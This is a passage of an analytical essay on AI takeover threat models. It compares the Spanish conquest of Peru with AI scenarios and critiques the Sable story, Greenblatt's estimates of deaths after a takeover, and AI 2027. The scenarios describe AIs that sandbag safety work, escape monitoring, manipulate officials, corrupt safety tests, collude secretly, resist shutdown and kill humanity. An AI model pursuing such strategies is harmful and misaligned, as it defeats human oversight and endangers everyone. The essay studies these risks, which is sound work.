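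Kokotajlo seems to be right about the numbers for Peru. Estimates of deaths in the first Andean epidemic run from 30 to 50 per cent, and the much larger losses came over the following decades, so Pizarro still faced an empire of millions. But disease also had political effects. It killed the emperor and his heir, which started the civil war that gave the Spaniards allies such as the Cañari. The caveat therefore looks correct, at least for Peru, and Kokotajlo was probably wrong to drop it. This may not weaken his argument much, since, as he says, civil wars and periods of unrest are common.

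Another objection is that the technological gap was larger than Kokotajlo allows. At Kokotajlo's talk, Daniel Filan suggested that armour which Aztec weapons couldn't pierce was, in a sense, a godlike power. Kokotajlo answered that many Spaniards gave up their metal armour for the Aztecs' cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good, and that the Aztecs came close to wiping out the Spaniards several times. The Inca also adapted, and within four years of first seeing cavalry charge they were destroying whole Spanish columns. A modest initial gap is less reassuring with AI, because an AI that kept improving might pull further ahead while people were still learning to fight it.

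Pizarro also had the support of the Spanish crown. He had a royal licence to conquer Peru, and reinforcements kept arriving, including about 150 men under Almagro early in 1533. Kokotajlo plays down this support but concedes that speaking for a powerful state may have been crucial in getting Cortés and Pizarro their first audiences. An AI acting against its developer would have no such state supporting it, though it might be able to recruit much faster by copying itself. The crown's role also affects who counts as the winner. Pizarro died within nine years of Cajamarca, and a royal official completed the conquest. The first AI to gain control might similarly lose it to another AI or to people.

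The structure of the Inca state also helped the Spanish, because one man ruled it and whoever held him captive could give orders to all of it. Today, capturing one person would not bring nearly 200 governments under control, so an AI would have to win them over separately or find something that many of them depend on.

The conquerors were also human, and they needed other people's labour. They ate what Andeans grew and got rich from the silver Andeans mined. Toledo supplied the mines at Potosí with workers through the mita, an Inca system of compulsory work for the state. In a discussion after Kokotajlo's talk about Mexico, one participant said the Spaniards had left most native power structures in place at first, because they didn't speak the languages and relied on local elites to collect tribute.

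This need gave the Spaniards a strong reason to keep people alive, but the population of the former empire still fell from perhaps 10 to 15 million in 1520 to less than 3 million in 1570, mainly through diseases the conquerors unintentionally brought. Forced labour and mercury poisoning in the mines added to the deaths. An AI that needed human workers might also greatly harm them by accident or by working them too hard. It might also learn to do without them, so Peru is a better guide to how an AI might gain control than to what it would do afterwards.

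### Other precedents, other odds

Estimates of the risk can vary widely with the choice of precedent. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected reference classes for AI that is more capable than people, meaning sets of past events similar enough that their frequency gives a starting estimate. Depending on which classes he used and how he combined them, he put the chance that such an AI causes human extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. His estimates of the share of humanity's current resources that AI would control ranged from 5 to 60 per cent.

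His weighted averages for the first fifty years after such an AI arrives vary just as widely:

| Reference class | Human extinction | AI control of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent or capable species | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Other known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0.005% | Not estimated |
| Power of governments and corporations | Not estimated | 20% |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% | 13.7% (chance that a major invention transforms the world) |
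| AI systems to date | 0.07% | 30.5% |
| Serious defects in products | 2.3% | Not estimated |

The extinction figures differ by a factor of more than a thousand, and even within a single class, the estimate depends heavily on which species are counted. About half of all species of large animals died out in the millennia after humans spread across the world. Counting humans as the only intelligent species gives an estimate of 50 per cent. But there are eight species of great ape, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, the other seven have caused no extinctions, so counting all eight lowers the average to about 6 per cent. Counting all 450 or so primate species lowers it to about 0.1 per cent.

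Critics call this "reference-class tennis", because each side answers the other's precedent with one it prefers. Freitas-Groff accepts part of the criticism but thinks comparing classes is still useful, because some are more plausible than others and the comparison shows which ones a high or low estimate relies on. In his survey, for instance, only the large animals give an extinction risk above about 50 per cent.

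None of Freitas-Groff's six classes consists of conquests. He considered using the disappearance of indigenous peoples, but left it out because much of it was absorption or assimilation rather than extinction. Peru would show the same pattern, since the Andean peoples survived, in terribly reduced numbers, but lost control of nearly everything they had. Adding conquests like this one would raise the estimate for takeover much more than the estimate for extinction. Freitas-Groff had already found, to his surprise, that takeover looked far more likely.

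How far it would go up depends on how often small expeditions failed. Asked about this after his talk, Kokotajlo guessed that between six and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little, and died of starvation or something similar. He didn't have a full answer for the rest of the world. Peru is good evidence that a small force can take over an empire, but without a proper count of the failures, it is hardly any evidence of how often one would succeed.

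## Sable: a superintelligence that kills everyone, and whether a victor would

Pizarro's men ate Andean food and grew rich on Andean silver, so they never stopped needing the people they had conquered. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine a conqueror that stops needing the people it conquers. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. The middle part of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) tells the story of Sable, an AI that takes over the world in about three years and then destroys humanity. SuperSummary's study guide to the book gives the plot chapter by chapter.

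### What Sable needs people for

A company called Galvanic trains Sable in the near future, tests it overnight on hard mathematical problems, and releases it to business customers a few days later. During the test, Sable develops plans that Galvanic doesn't know about. Soon an unmonitored copy is coordinating all the others.

Sable could already do people terrible harm, but as Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* (2025), it doesn't kill everyone at this point because the power would fail and nobody would maintain the data centres. It also can't simply make itself cleverer, because further training might change its aims along with its abilities. Sable therefore has the same trouble with its successors that Galvanic had with Sable. For now, it depends on people to keep the power stations and chip factories running and to build robots.

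Meanwhile, other organisations are developing AIs, and Sable can't sabotage all of them. It looks for a way to weaken people's control without wrecking the machinery they maintain. It secretly causes a slow-killing epidemic that people can treat only with Sable's help, which lets it choose whom to save. Six months later, a tenth of the world's population is dead. Every advanced chip is running Sable in search of treatments, and people no longer object when machines take over the jobs of the dead. A year after that, the illness keeps coming back despite treatment, and factories are building humanoid robots to replace workers as they die.

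Unlike Čapek's robots, which learned what they needed humans for only after killing them, Sable works this out first. It then builds a substitute and lets people die at roughly the rate the substitute arrives.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview in Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra calls the threshold that Sable is heading for "self-sufficient AI". Such an AI has its own mines, factories and robots, and needs no human labour, mental or physical, to keep increasing its numbers. It would carry on even if a plague killed everybody.

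Sable crosses this threshold about three years after leaving the laboratory. By then it understands its own workings well enough to redesign itself without changing what it wants, and it quickly becomes a superintelligence. Within about a week, it has tools far more advanced than those of human industry. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that it probably kills the remaining people deliberately, but that its building projects would kill them anyway. Waste heat from its power plants boils the oceans. Solar collectors cover the farmland, and a swarm of them around the sun cuts off the light. Sable turns Earth and the other solid planets into computers, factories and probes, and sends the probes to other stars.

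### When the defeat happens

Galvanic loses first, when the unmonitored copy starts running. Governments have lost very little at that stage, because they could still cut the power to the data centres if they knew of a reason to. The epidemic makes this a much harder choice, since switching Sable off would mean abandoning the sick, but it would still be possible, and the survivors could outlast Sable if each had to do without the other.

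The loss becomes irreversible once robots can run the power grid and the factories by themselves. The story gives no date for this, but it must happen before the oceans boil, possibly months before, while human doctors and engineers are still going to work.

The Inca defeat can be dated fairly well to the siege of Cusco, because the Inca tried to reverse the conquest and failed. Nobody in Sable's world makes a similar attempt. For more than two years, people could stop the AI but don't know they have an opponent. The reverse happens in *R.U.R.*, where the managers had something the robots needed and the robots didn't know it.

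Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, finds this ignorance hard to believe. When the story begins, Sable can already prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous math problem that nobody had solved when Kraus was writing. Yet Galvanic does no real safety testing, no country has meaningful rules for AI, and nobody suspects an AI of causing an epidemic that lasts for years. Kraus also points out that people could make many of Sable's obstacles harder to overcome. For example, companies could guard their models better.

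Alexander complains that Sable becomes dangerous all at once, through a new technique that the authors invented for the purpose. He expects many competing AIs that improve over years, and he thinks companies will hand them the economy because it makes money. In that case, most of the plot is unnecessary. The epidemic mainly serves to persuade people to give Sable their chips and jobs, and they might do that for profit, without anyone dying.

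Yudkowsky and Soares answer some of this. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, they say they chose an especially slow and comprehensible course of events, and that Sable could plausibly have become a superintelligence straight after the first night. In *Resources for Part II* they add that the scenario isn't a prediction, because even a few plausible choices by a storyteller make any particular path very unlikely. They predict only the ending, and compare this to predicting that Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, will win a game, which anyone can do without being able to predict its moves.

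The comparison with Stockfish is a good reason to think that a much more capable opponent would beat humanity, but not that it would then kill everyone. A chess game ends at checkmate, so it doesn't show what a winner does with the loser afterwards. That depends on what the winner wants and how much it would have to give up to leave people alone.

### Why a victor might kill everyone

Soares made the case in an earlier post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, about an AI that is completely indifferent to people and has goals that more resources would help it achieve. Living things contain matter and energy that it could use. Soares recalls, without having checked the figure for years, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight falling on it. The biosphere's energy is tiny compared with the sun's output, but an indifferent AI can use both,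 and it will harvest the biosphere as long as it gets out more energy than it puts in.

It could also kill people indirectly. If it surrounded the sun with collectors, Earth would freeze. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who replied to the post, thought very fast industrial growth would ruin the climate first, and that this was more important and easier to believe.

Soares also argues that a humanity that has just built one superintelligence could build a second, which might threaten the first. He thinks the AI would find it easier to get rid of people than to watch them forever and catch every attempt. This argument is convincing for an AI in Sable's position during its first two years, when it fears competitors and has limited means, but weaker for an AI that has already won. Another reader pointed out that running several superintelligent guards for every living person would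 take little energy compared with keeping that person alive.

Soares doesn't think people could survive for long by making themselves useful to an AI. He compares them to horses, whose numbers fell sharply once there were cars. Those that remain are mostly kept because some people like having them. He expects an AI to trade with people only until it can rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. After that, they would survive only if the AI enjoyed having them around, and nobody knows how to build an AI that does.

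In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky answers people who doubt that such a powerful AI would bother with a planet as small as Earth. He argues that the AI would not give up even the small amount of energy needed to spare it. Leaving a gap in its solar collectors large enough to keep Earth lit would lose the AI about one part in two billion of the sun's output. The same share of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune was $77, and he would not send you $77 just because he was rich.

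This is a good reply to anyone who feels safe merely because the solar system is big, but it is a flawed guide to what the AI would choose. Arnault only declines to give a stranger money, whereas the AI would knowingly kill people by taking away light they already have. Most billionaires would presumably give up $77 rather than kill somebody for it. An AI might have no such scruple, but the small size of the sum doesn't settle that.

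MIRI's leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent if governments don't respond aggressively and soon. That figure already accounts for the possibility that AIs never take over. If extinction would come through a takeover, as they expect, the chance of extinction after a takeover must be at least as high.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt agrees in his Redwood Research notes that if AIs held effectively all power and had no motive to keep people alive, everyone would die, but he doubts that they would have no motive at all. Given a takeover, he puts the chance of literal extinction within 300 years at about 25 per cent, and expected deaths at about 50 per cent of the people now living. The second figure is an average over all the ways a takeover might go, weighted by how likely each is, so it isn't a prediction that half of humanity would die.

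He thinks everybody dies in a quarter of takeovers, and that about 35 per cent of people die on average in the rest. The average share of people killed across all takeovers is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 0.51.

Greenblatt reaches these figures by looking at three causes of death.

| Cause | Chance that it kills everyone | Chance or scale of lesser losses |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die, extinction included; about 30% of people die on average |
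| The takeover itself | 5%, if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction | About 25% of people die on average, on the same condition |
| Active motives to kill or drastically alter people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |

For industrial expansion, he starts with an 85 per cent chance that the AIs have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. He gives a 20 per cent chance that a slight motive isn't enough to save them, then lowers this to 15 per cent because some AIs might care much more than slightly. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.85 gives a 72 per cent chance that the motive exists and is enough, so people are in serious trouble in the other 28 per cent of takeovers. He lowers this slightly, to about 25 per cent, to account for AIs that don't want to grow quickly.

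How many people die in the takeover itself depends on how strong the AIs are. Weak ones may have to kill a lot of people to be confident of winning or of staying in power afterwards, and failed attempts by other AIs could kill many more. But killing could provoke a stronger response from people, whereas an AI that waits can keep gathering power. An AI that killed people would also lose any human allies it still needed. Greenblatt also notes that human coups are surprisingly bloodless. One reader objected that the leaders of a coup want a population to rule, and an AI doesn't. That is a fair objection to the comparison, though an AI at Sable's early stage wants a population for a different reason.

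Active motives are the least likely cause. People feature heavily in an AI's training, so it might end up with strange preferences about them, such as wanting everyone's brain rewired to approve of the AI. Greenblatt counts such rewiring as death if it turns someone into a very different person without their consent.

The three chances of extinction add up to about 23 per cent (15 + 4 + about 4), which Greenblatt rounds to 25. A similar sum roughly reproduces the 35 per cent figure. If humanity avoids extinction, the takeover kills about 21 per cent of people on average, industrial expansion about 16 per cent, and active motives perhaps 3 per cent. The total is 40 per cent, or a bit less after removing double-counting.

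The arithmetic is sound, but the inputs are guesses, as Greenblatt says himself. He calls the essay low-effort notes, and his numbers have changed over time. In an earlier comment on Soares's post he gave a 50 per cent chance that AIs would kill more than 99 per cent of people after a takeover, and he later cut this to 20 per cent. In the Redwood Research discussion he became more pessimistic again, raising the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity from about 25 per cent to about 35 per cent. He also put the chance of an outcome "effectively like extinction" at perhaps 25 per cent. If that last figure is also for industrial expansion alone, it is up from 15 per cent.

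### What slight concern would buy

Greenblatt's limited optimism rests on how little an AI would lose by sparing people. Because the universe is expanding, distant galaxies are constantly moving out of reach, so an AI that starts later will get slightly fewer of them. He thinks that rounding people up into shelters would probably delay the AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The galaxies move out of reach over billions of years, so the AI would lose well under a billionth of everything it could ever have. Leaving Earth in good condition takes longer, but he thinks the AI would probably still lose less than a billionth.

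If sparing humanity takes only about a trillionth of an AI's resources, the AI doesn't need to love humanity to do it. Christiano points out that people routinely spend more than that share of their resources on things they barely care about, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they don't believe in. For the whole human race, a trillionth is about $100 a year. He can't think of a plausible model of AI psychology that would let us be confident an AI wouldn't care a little, one way or the other, about the civilisation that made it.

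The AI might also keep people alive in exchange for something from another party, such as aliens it might one day meet who value living humans. More speculatively, it might take part in acausal trade, in which parties that never communicate do each other favours because each can predict how the other would respond. For instance, the winners of some other conflict might run simulations of AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated their makers, and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that couldn't be sure it wasn't in such a simulation would have a reason to be kind. Greenblatt attributes about 60 per cent of his expectation that people might survive to trade, and about 40 per cent to the AI's own preferences.

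He lists three situations in which slight concern would not be enough:

- The AI is impatient. If it heavily discounts the future, a month's delay might cost it more than one part in a million of what it values. Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs are less likely to attempt a takeover and more likely to accept a deal with people.
- Several AIs are racing each other. A short delay costs AIs as a group next to nothing, but it can cost one of them most of its share. Christiano thought this kind of conflict was the likeliest reason for humanity to die after a takeover.
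- The AI makes a mistake, or never gets round to it. Human organisations are very bad at carrying out tiny priorities that have nothing to do with their main work. Greenblatt thinks a superintelligence would probably do better, but he isn't sure.

Several readers thought he had the default backwards. One of them values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents, and he spends his whole fruit budget on peaches rather than putting one per cent of it towards apples. Likewise, an AI might value a living humanity a little but value what it could build out of a galaxy far more, and so choose the galaxy every time. Even a billionth of the reachable universe is something like a whole galaxy, with a hundred billion stars.

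Greenblatt replied that this describes a slight preference, while he means a willingness to spend a small share of one's resources, however large that share is in absolute terms. He thinks even quite utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy. He claims only that caring in this way is fairly natural for a mind, not that AIs must do so.

Another reader's numerical example shows how much this distinction matters. Suppose an AI counts killing one person as a loss of 1 and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. Killing 8 billion people is then a loss of 8 billion, far more than our solar system is worth to it, and the reader concluded that this AI would slow its expansion to spare them. But if the delay means losing a galaxy of a hundred billion stars, waiting is a loss of 100 trillion. The AI would then wait only if it counted each death as a loss of at least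 about 12,500. An AI that sets aside a billionth of whatever it owns for people would spare them in either case.

The same reader put the chance that an AI would care even slightly, for any reason, at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Replacing the 85 per cent in Greenblatt's calculation with 12.5 per cent leaves about an 11 per cent chance that concern exists and is enough, so a large share of humanity dies in nearly nine takeovers out of ten. This one input seems to account for most of the difference between Greenblatt's view and that of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

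Yudkowsky and Soares give their reason for a low number in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also on the book's website. They accept that an AI might pick up some human-like preferences, but think most of these wouldn't help. An AI that was fond of people might edit them to suit its other tastes, as people might well edit child-killing mosquitoes out of nature if they could. To leave humans flourishing, it would have to care about exactly the right thing, which they regard as a very small target. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* they allow that survival is possible. They compare the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might just manage to save him.

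Their point about editing is good, but it mostly concerns whether people would live well, and many of the AIs they describe would leave somebody alive. Soares concedes something similar in his exchange with Christiano. He says he isn't arguing with high confidence against a small human future on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo, and that his post covers only AIs that don't care at all. The remaining dispute is about how likely complete indifference is, and nobody has good evidence about that for a mind that doesn't exist yet.

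### Half of humanity or nearly all of it

One commenter on Greenblatt's essay put the expected death toll of an AI takeover at about 89 per cent of humanity. On this view, the toll would almost always be either very low or close to total. If people saw that the oceans were about to boil, they would fight, and the AI would either lose or exterminate them. Hospitals, armies and power grids keep losses low until they collapse, and then deaths rise sharply. Air accidents show the same pattern. The great majority kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill around half of the passengers.

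The commenter's overall forecast gives a 29 per cent chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant kept in something like a zoo, an 8 per cent chance that a superintelligence kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent. Getting 89 per cent from this forecast requires counting the first two outcomes as the takeovers and assuming that about half the people die in the second, which gives (29 + 4) ÷ (29 + 8), or 33 ÷ 37.

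The 89 per cent seems to assume that a superintelligence which kills almost nobody hasn't taken over. Greenblatt's definition doesn't require deaths, since AIs could seize all power without killing anyone. If 10 of the 63 percentage points were bloodless takeovers, expected deaths would fall to 33 ÷ 47, or 70 per cent. If 20 were, expected deaths would fall to 58 per cent, which is not very far from Greenblatt's estimate.

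The commenter may still be right that outcomes cluster at the extremes, since a coin toss between everyone dying and no one dying also averages 50 per cent. The argument about fighting back is less persuasive. It applies to a half-finished takeover, in which people can still seriously damage the AI. Once the AI has effectively all power, a desperate uprising is hardly a threat, and an AI with a slight wish to keep people alive could put it down without killing everyone.

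### How the survivors might live

Keeping people alive as software would take the fewest resources. Greenblatt thinks an AI could scan people's brains and run them as computer emulations, or uploads, using something like a trillionth of its resources. Keeping people physically alive would take more, and preserving Earth more still. An AI that cared only very slightly about people might therefore boil the oceans and keep humanity in shelters. Once it had spread to other stars, it could give the survivors a whole star using almost no more of its resources, although they would have lost Earth.

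Estimates of how many people would die depend on whether being uploaded counts as surviving, which is partly a matter of definition. Greenblatt counts uploading someone without consent as death unless the person would be content with it on reflection, and he also counts a stored copy that nobody ever runs as death. One reader thought many people, especially religious ones, would find being uploaded more frightening than dying. Consent might not mean much if the AI has forced people to choose between death, a poor life on a ruined planet and a very comfortable life as software.

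Trade could make things worse for survivors. An AI that kept people only because some alien might want them wouldn't know what the alien wanted. One reader argued that the AI would do best to store people in a form it could sell to anybody, and that stored copies keep more options open than a living population. Greenblatt thought it more likely that anyone willing to pay for humans would care what the humans wanted.

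Yudkowsky and Soares describe, as illustrations rather than forecasts, several grim reserves in which an AI might keep humans. The AI might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, even if they came to hate those values. It might let people develop, but push them towards its own odd tastes. Or it might upload everyone into a simulated world and leave them alone there, and the first person to master the controls would be dictator until the stars went out.

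The mildest case is a preserved Earth, with its oceans, cities and governments intact. This resembles Bales's example in which humanity keeps its home and AIs take the rest of the galaxy. Many people would reasonably prefer this to any of the alternatives. Greenblatt and Soares both treat survival as secondary to who controls the long-run future. But another commenter on Soares's post replied that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who gets the galaxies. If that is right, they would see an enormous difference between Sable and an AI that leaves Earth alone, even though both take everything else.

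Neither AI gives people any power back. The inhabitants of a preserved Earth would have nothing the AI needed, so they couldn't bargain or strike. They would stay alive because the AI still wanted them to, or because somebody was still paying for them. They also couldn't regain power by building their own AI, the one thing a victor would have a strong reason to prevent. The proposal for preventing it with few resources and without killing anybody was to assign several superintelligent guards to every human being.

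## AI 2027: machines that govern first and kill later

Sable had to spread an epidemic before people would hand over their chips and jobs. *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, describes an AI that doesn't need an epidemic at that stage, because its government is eager for its help. By the time it kills almost everyone, in mid-2030, it has been in charge for about two and a half years and most people are very happy with it.

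The AI 2027 team held about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. Scott Alexander, who found Sable's plot needlessly elaborate, rewrote the drafts to make them readable. The story splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending after a single vote. The team forecast the story's dates in early 2025 and has since revised some of its expectations.

### An adviser nobody wants to lose

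OpenBrain, a fictional American company, leads in AI development. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind, helped by a stolen OpenBrain model. By September 2027, OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4 doing research at about 50 times human speed. Agent-4 wants to keep doing research and gaining influence. It cares about human preferences roughly as much as most people care about insects' preferences.

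The company's safety researchers notice that adding random noise to Agent-4 makes it better at some safety work, as if it had been doing that work badly on purpose. In October someone leaks their memo to the New York Times. A committee of company managers and government officials then votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, since the evidence is circumstantial and China is close behind.

Agent-4 stays at its company instead of trying to escape, and designs its successor, Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of an AI safety research podcast, Lifland explains why it stays. The leading companies own most of the chips, so a copy that escaped would probably fall behind the AIs it had left, and somebody might notice it. An AI that stays can take over the company's decisions and then the government's.

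By December, cabinet officials, generals and the most powerful members of Congress have access to Agent-5, and almost everyone with access talks to it for hours every day. It gives them better advice than any human could, arranges favours between them and quietly plays down arguments against its interests. China has offered unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, and most of the American public wants to negotiate. But OpenBrain's leaders argue that the President shouldn't stop while he is winning, and he agrees.

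Kokotajlo and colleagues say the story would still work if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. That is hard to believe, because a typical lobbyist has competitors, and officials know who pays him. Agent-5 succeeds largely because officials think it works for them and have no equally good adviser to check its advice against.

This advantage depends on one company being well ahead. Lifland said on AXRP that he now expects a closer race, in which rival companies could check each other and use their own AIs to watch for rogue ones. But he suspects that a government would come to trust one company's AI more than the others, which would bring much of the problem back.

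### The settlement and the good years

In 2028 OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public. People lose their jobs, but the government follows Agent-5's advice and handles the change so well that they are happy to be replaced. Agent-5 also warns the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, makes the same argument in Beijing. Both countries set up special zones where AIs direct the building of factories with very little regulation. Displaced workers move there for enormous salaries and follow the AIs' instructions through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year, the zones are making a million robots a month.

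At this stage, the AIs still need human labor, materials and permission. The robot economy would double in about a year on its own, and trade with the human economy makes it grow faster. The arms race gives people a patriotic reason to build the machines that will replace them.

DeepCent-2 is also misaligned, and it understands what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same. The two AIs have different goals but don't want to fight. In 2029 they propose a peace treaty under which both countries replace their AIs with a successor the two design together, Consensus-1, supposedly built to want the success of America, China and everyone else. International monitors watch the old chips being removed. The humans who sign the treaty don't know that Consensus-1 actually serves a compromise between the two AIs' own goals.

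By late 2029 poverty has ended and most diseases have cures. Leaders and managers go through the motions of their jobs, while everyone else lives on a luxurious basic income. Factories fill the zones and then large parts of the ocean, and Consensus-1 easily gets permission to build where people live. It builds around them for about three months, then decides they are too much of an obstacle and kills nearly all of them within hours, using biological weapons it has already spread in secret. Robots scan the brains of the dead and store the copies.

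### Losing control and noticing it

In *AI 2027*, December 2027 is the last month in which people have any plausible chance of controlling their future. Most people don't learn that the AI is hostile until it kills them.

| Date in the race ending | What people could still do | What they believed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | Stop using Agent-4 by a committee vote | The public is alarmed and the experts disagree |
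| December 2027 | Probably cut the power, if leaders wanted to | Things are going wonderfully |
| Late 2029 | Nothing that would work | The AIs could overpower everyone but are friendly |
| Mid-2030 | Nothing | The AIs were never friendly |

The December date is open to question. Agent-5 considers a coup that month but decides against it, because people could probably still "pull the plug". They also have far more physical power than it does, including nuclear weapons. So people lose the will to stop the AI well before they lose the means. To stop it, officials would have to give up the best adviser they have ever had because of warnings from people who sound like conspiracy theorists, while China is a few months behind. People lose the means in 2028 or 2029, as robots take over the factories and armies, though AI 2027 doesn't give an exact date.

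The point of no return is therefore a prediction about politics, and a less certain one than Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest. In the scenario, China's leader already fears misaligned AI in November 2027, so a bad accident early in 2028 could conceivably have revived the idea of a pause.

Unlike Sable's victims, people in "AI 2027" hear the warning, in October 2027. Congress issues subpoenas, European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. Later, people stop believing the warning. The disasters that critics predicted don't arrive, safety researchers become a joke, and Agent-5 has corrupted the tests that might have proved the researchers right. More publicity wouldn't help much here, because a hostile AI that is biding its time looks the same from week to week as a loyal one.

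### The slowdown ending

In the other ending the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the memory that Agent-4's copies share, questions them separately and catches them telling contradictory lies. It shuts Agent-4 down and builds new systems that reason in readable English. By April 2028 it has a superintelligence called Safer-4 that does what its owners tell it.

Those owners are a very small group. The President has merged OpenBrain's American competitors into the company, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent. An Oversight Committee of ten to twenty people, roughly half technology executives and half government officials, has the final say over the AI's instructions. The opposition candidate, who argues that Congress should control the AI instead, loses the 2028 election.

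In *AI 2027*, China's AI, DeepCent-2, is still misaligned and betrays its own government. It secretly offers Safer-4 a bargain in which Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space for its American owners and freedom to act as it likes on Earth, while DeepCent-2 gets the rest of space. For a few per cent more, DeepCent-2 will also help overthrow the Chinese state. The White House learns of the whole offer, but Beijing is told a cover story about peace. In 2030 a bloodless coup leads to elections in China, and countries begin joining a world government that carries the United Nations' name but is obviously under American control.

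Almost everyone is far better off than in the race ending, since they are alive, comfortable and free of poverty, but they are not much better represented. Chinese citizens gain a vote, though a foreign committee controls the world order. Even Americans elect politicians who mostly don't command the AIs. Most of humanity is disenfranchised in Bales's sense, and whether it is also dominated depends on the character of a dozen or so people.

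Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix on who rules the future. They think the committee might split, with one side appealing to Congress, so that power spreads and perhaps returns to the public. They find it equally possible that the committee keeps its power indefinitely. They suspect its members would have settled the matter among themselves in 2028, before outsiders could see it. The chance of a split is an advantage over the race ending, because a losing faction of humans has a reason to go public and Consensus-1 has no factions.

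AI 2027 describes the 2028 economy in almost the same words in both endings, including the generous politicians and the workers who are happy to be replaced. An ordinary person living through that year couldn't tell which ending they were in. Even the experts might not know, because AIs wrote most of the tests that cleared Safer-4. The safety team knows that if Safer-4 is misaligned, they will find out too late.

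The team doesn't recommend this ending either. Lifland told AXRP that they had tried to write a version in which making AI safe took longer than two or three months, but couldn't come up with politics for it that seemed realistic.

### What the forecasters have changed

When the team began writing, Kokotajlo's median estimate for when AI would match human abilities was 2027, but Lifland told AXRP that it had moved somewhat later by the time the scenario came out. In a note added in November 2025, *AI 2027* explains that 2027 was the single most likely year at publication, and that the authors' medians were somewhat later.

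Since then their estimates have moved both later and earlier. They track a milestone called the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the team's forecasts slightly earlier again and put real progress at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's speed. At 75 per cent, the events the scenario places in December 2027 would happen near the end of 2028. AI Futures Project's follow-up, *AI 2040*, is a recommendation rather than a prediction. It uses a slower timeline, in which superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if America and China hadn't agreed to delay it.

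The team counts one prediction for mid-2026 as a clear miss, that the Chinese state would merge its AI projects and pour resources into them. This weakens the story a little, because fear of China decides the committee's vote in the race ending. But the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also puts the best Chinese models only about four months behind on one measure, a gap small enough to cause that fear.

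A change in the expected speed of AI progress matters more. In the scenario, AI takes nine months to go from outperforming the best programmers to outperforming everyone at everything. The team has since accounted for the time needed to retrain models, and now thinks very fast jumps are less likely. Lifland told AXRP that his median for a similar jump was two years, with a substantial chance of ten or more. A slower climb would give courts, rival companies and foreign governments more time to examine the adviser before officials felt they couldn't work without it.

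### A government that some people accept

Nobody in either ending knowingly agrees to be ruled by a machine, but many people do in a story from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025). The paper sorts the ways AI could kill everyone by who intends it: a state, an institution, a few individuals, an AI or nobody. Its stories are meant for people who ask how AI might cause extinction.

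In this scenario, companies sell AI that is better than people at all essential economic work. A strong taboo forbids these systems from doing anything that affects a person without that person's consent. The systems therefore work in closed facilities and run companies through human employees, who carry out instructions that robots could follow if it were legal. The AI-run companies outperform the others, and people gradually entrust almost all their goals to them.

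The taboo doesn't cover narrower systems. One of these makes entertaining content for a social media company and has picked up a human-like wish to survive from being trained to imitate people. It worries that people might switch it off, or die out in a disaster and stop supplying its electricity. It gets hold of a copy of one of the more general systems, and the two announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots.

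More than a few per cent of humanity, but less than half, accept the AIs as the new government because they would rather join a rising power than oppose it. Supporters and opponents of the new government then fight a world war that kills a large part of humanity, and the supporters win with the AIs' help. The survivors lead pleasant lives, and many fall in love with AI companions whose job is to keep them calm. Meanwhile, the AIs privately build a robot economy that needs no humans. Once it works, they start harvesting all living things, including people, as fuel and building material.

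The officials in *AI 2027* approve every step but believe they are using an assistant, whereas the minority in Critch and Tsimerman's story know that they are accepting an AI as their ruler. They have no right to accept it on everyone else's behalf, but they provide it with soldiers, much as the Huanca and Cañari did for Pizarro, and like those peoples they later find that the alliance was worth little.

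Because humans do much of the fighting against each other, the AIs only have to be strong enough to tip the balance. The plan is still odd for a system that was afraid of a disaster cutting off its power. People already trusted AIs to run their companies, so it could have kept gaining influence quietly, as Agent-5 does. The announcement makes sense only if the AI is careless, in a hurry, or expects people to discover it soon. The AIs in the race ending avoid war and use the threat of it to get their factories.

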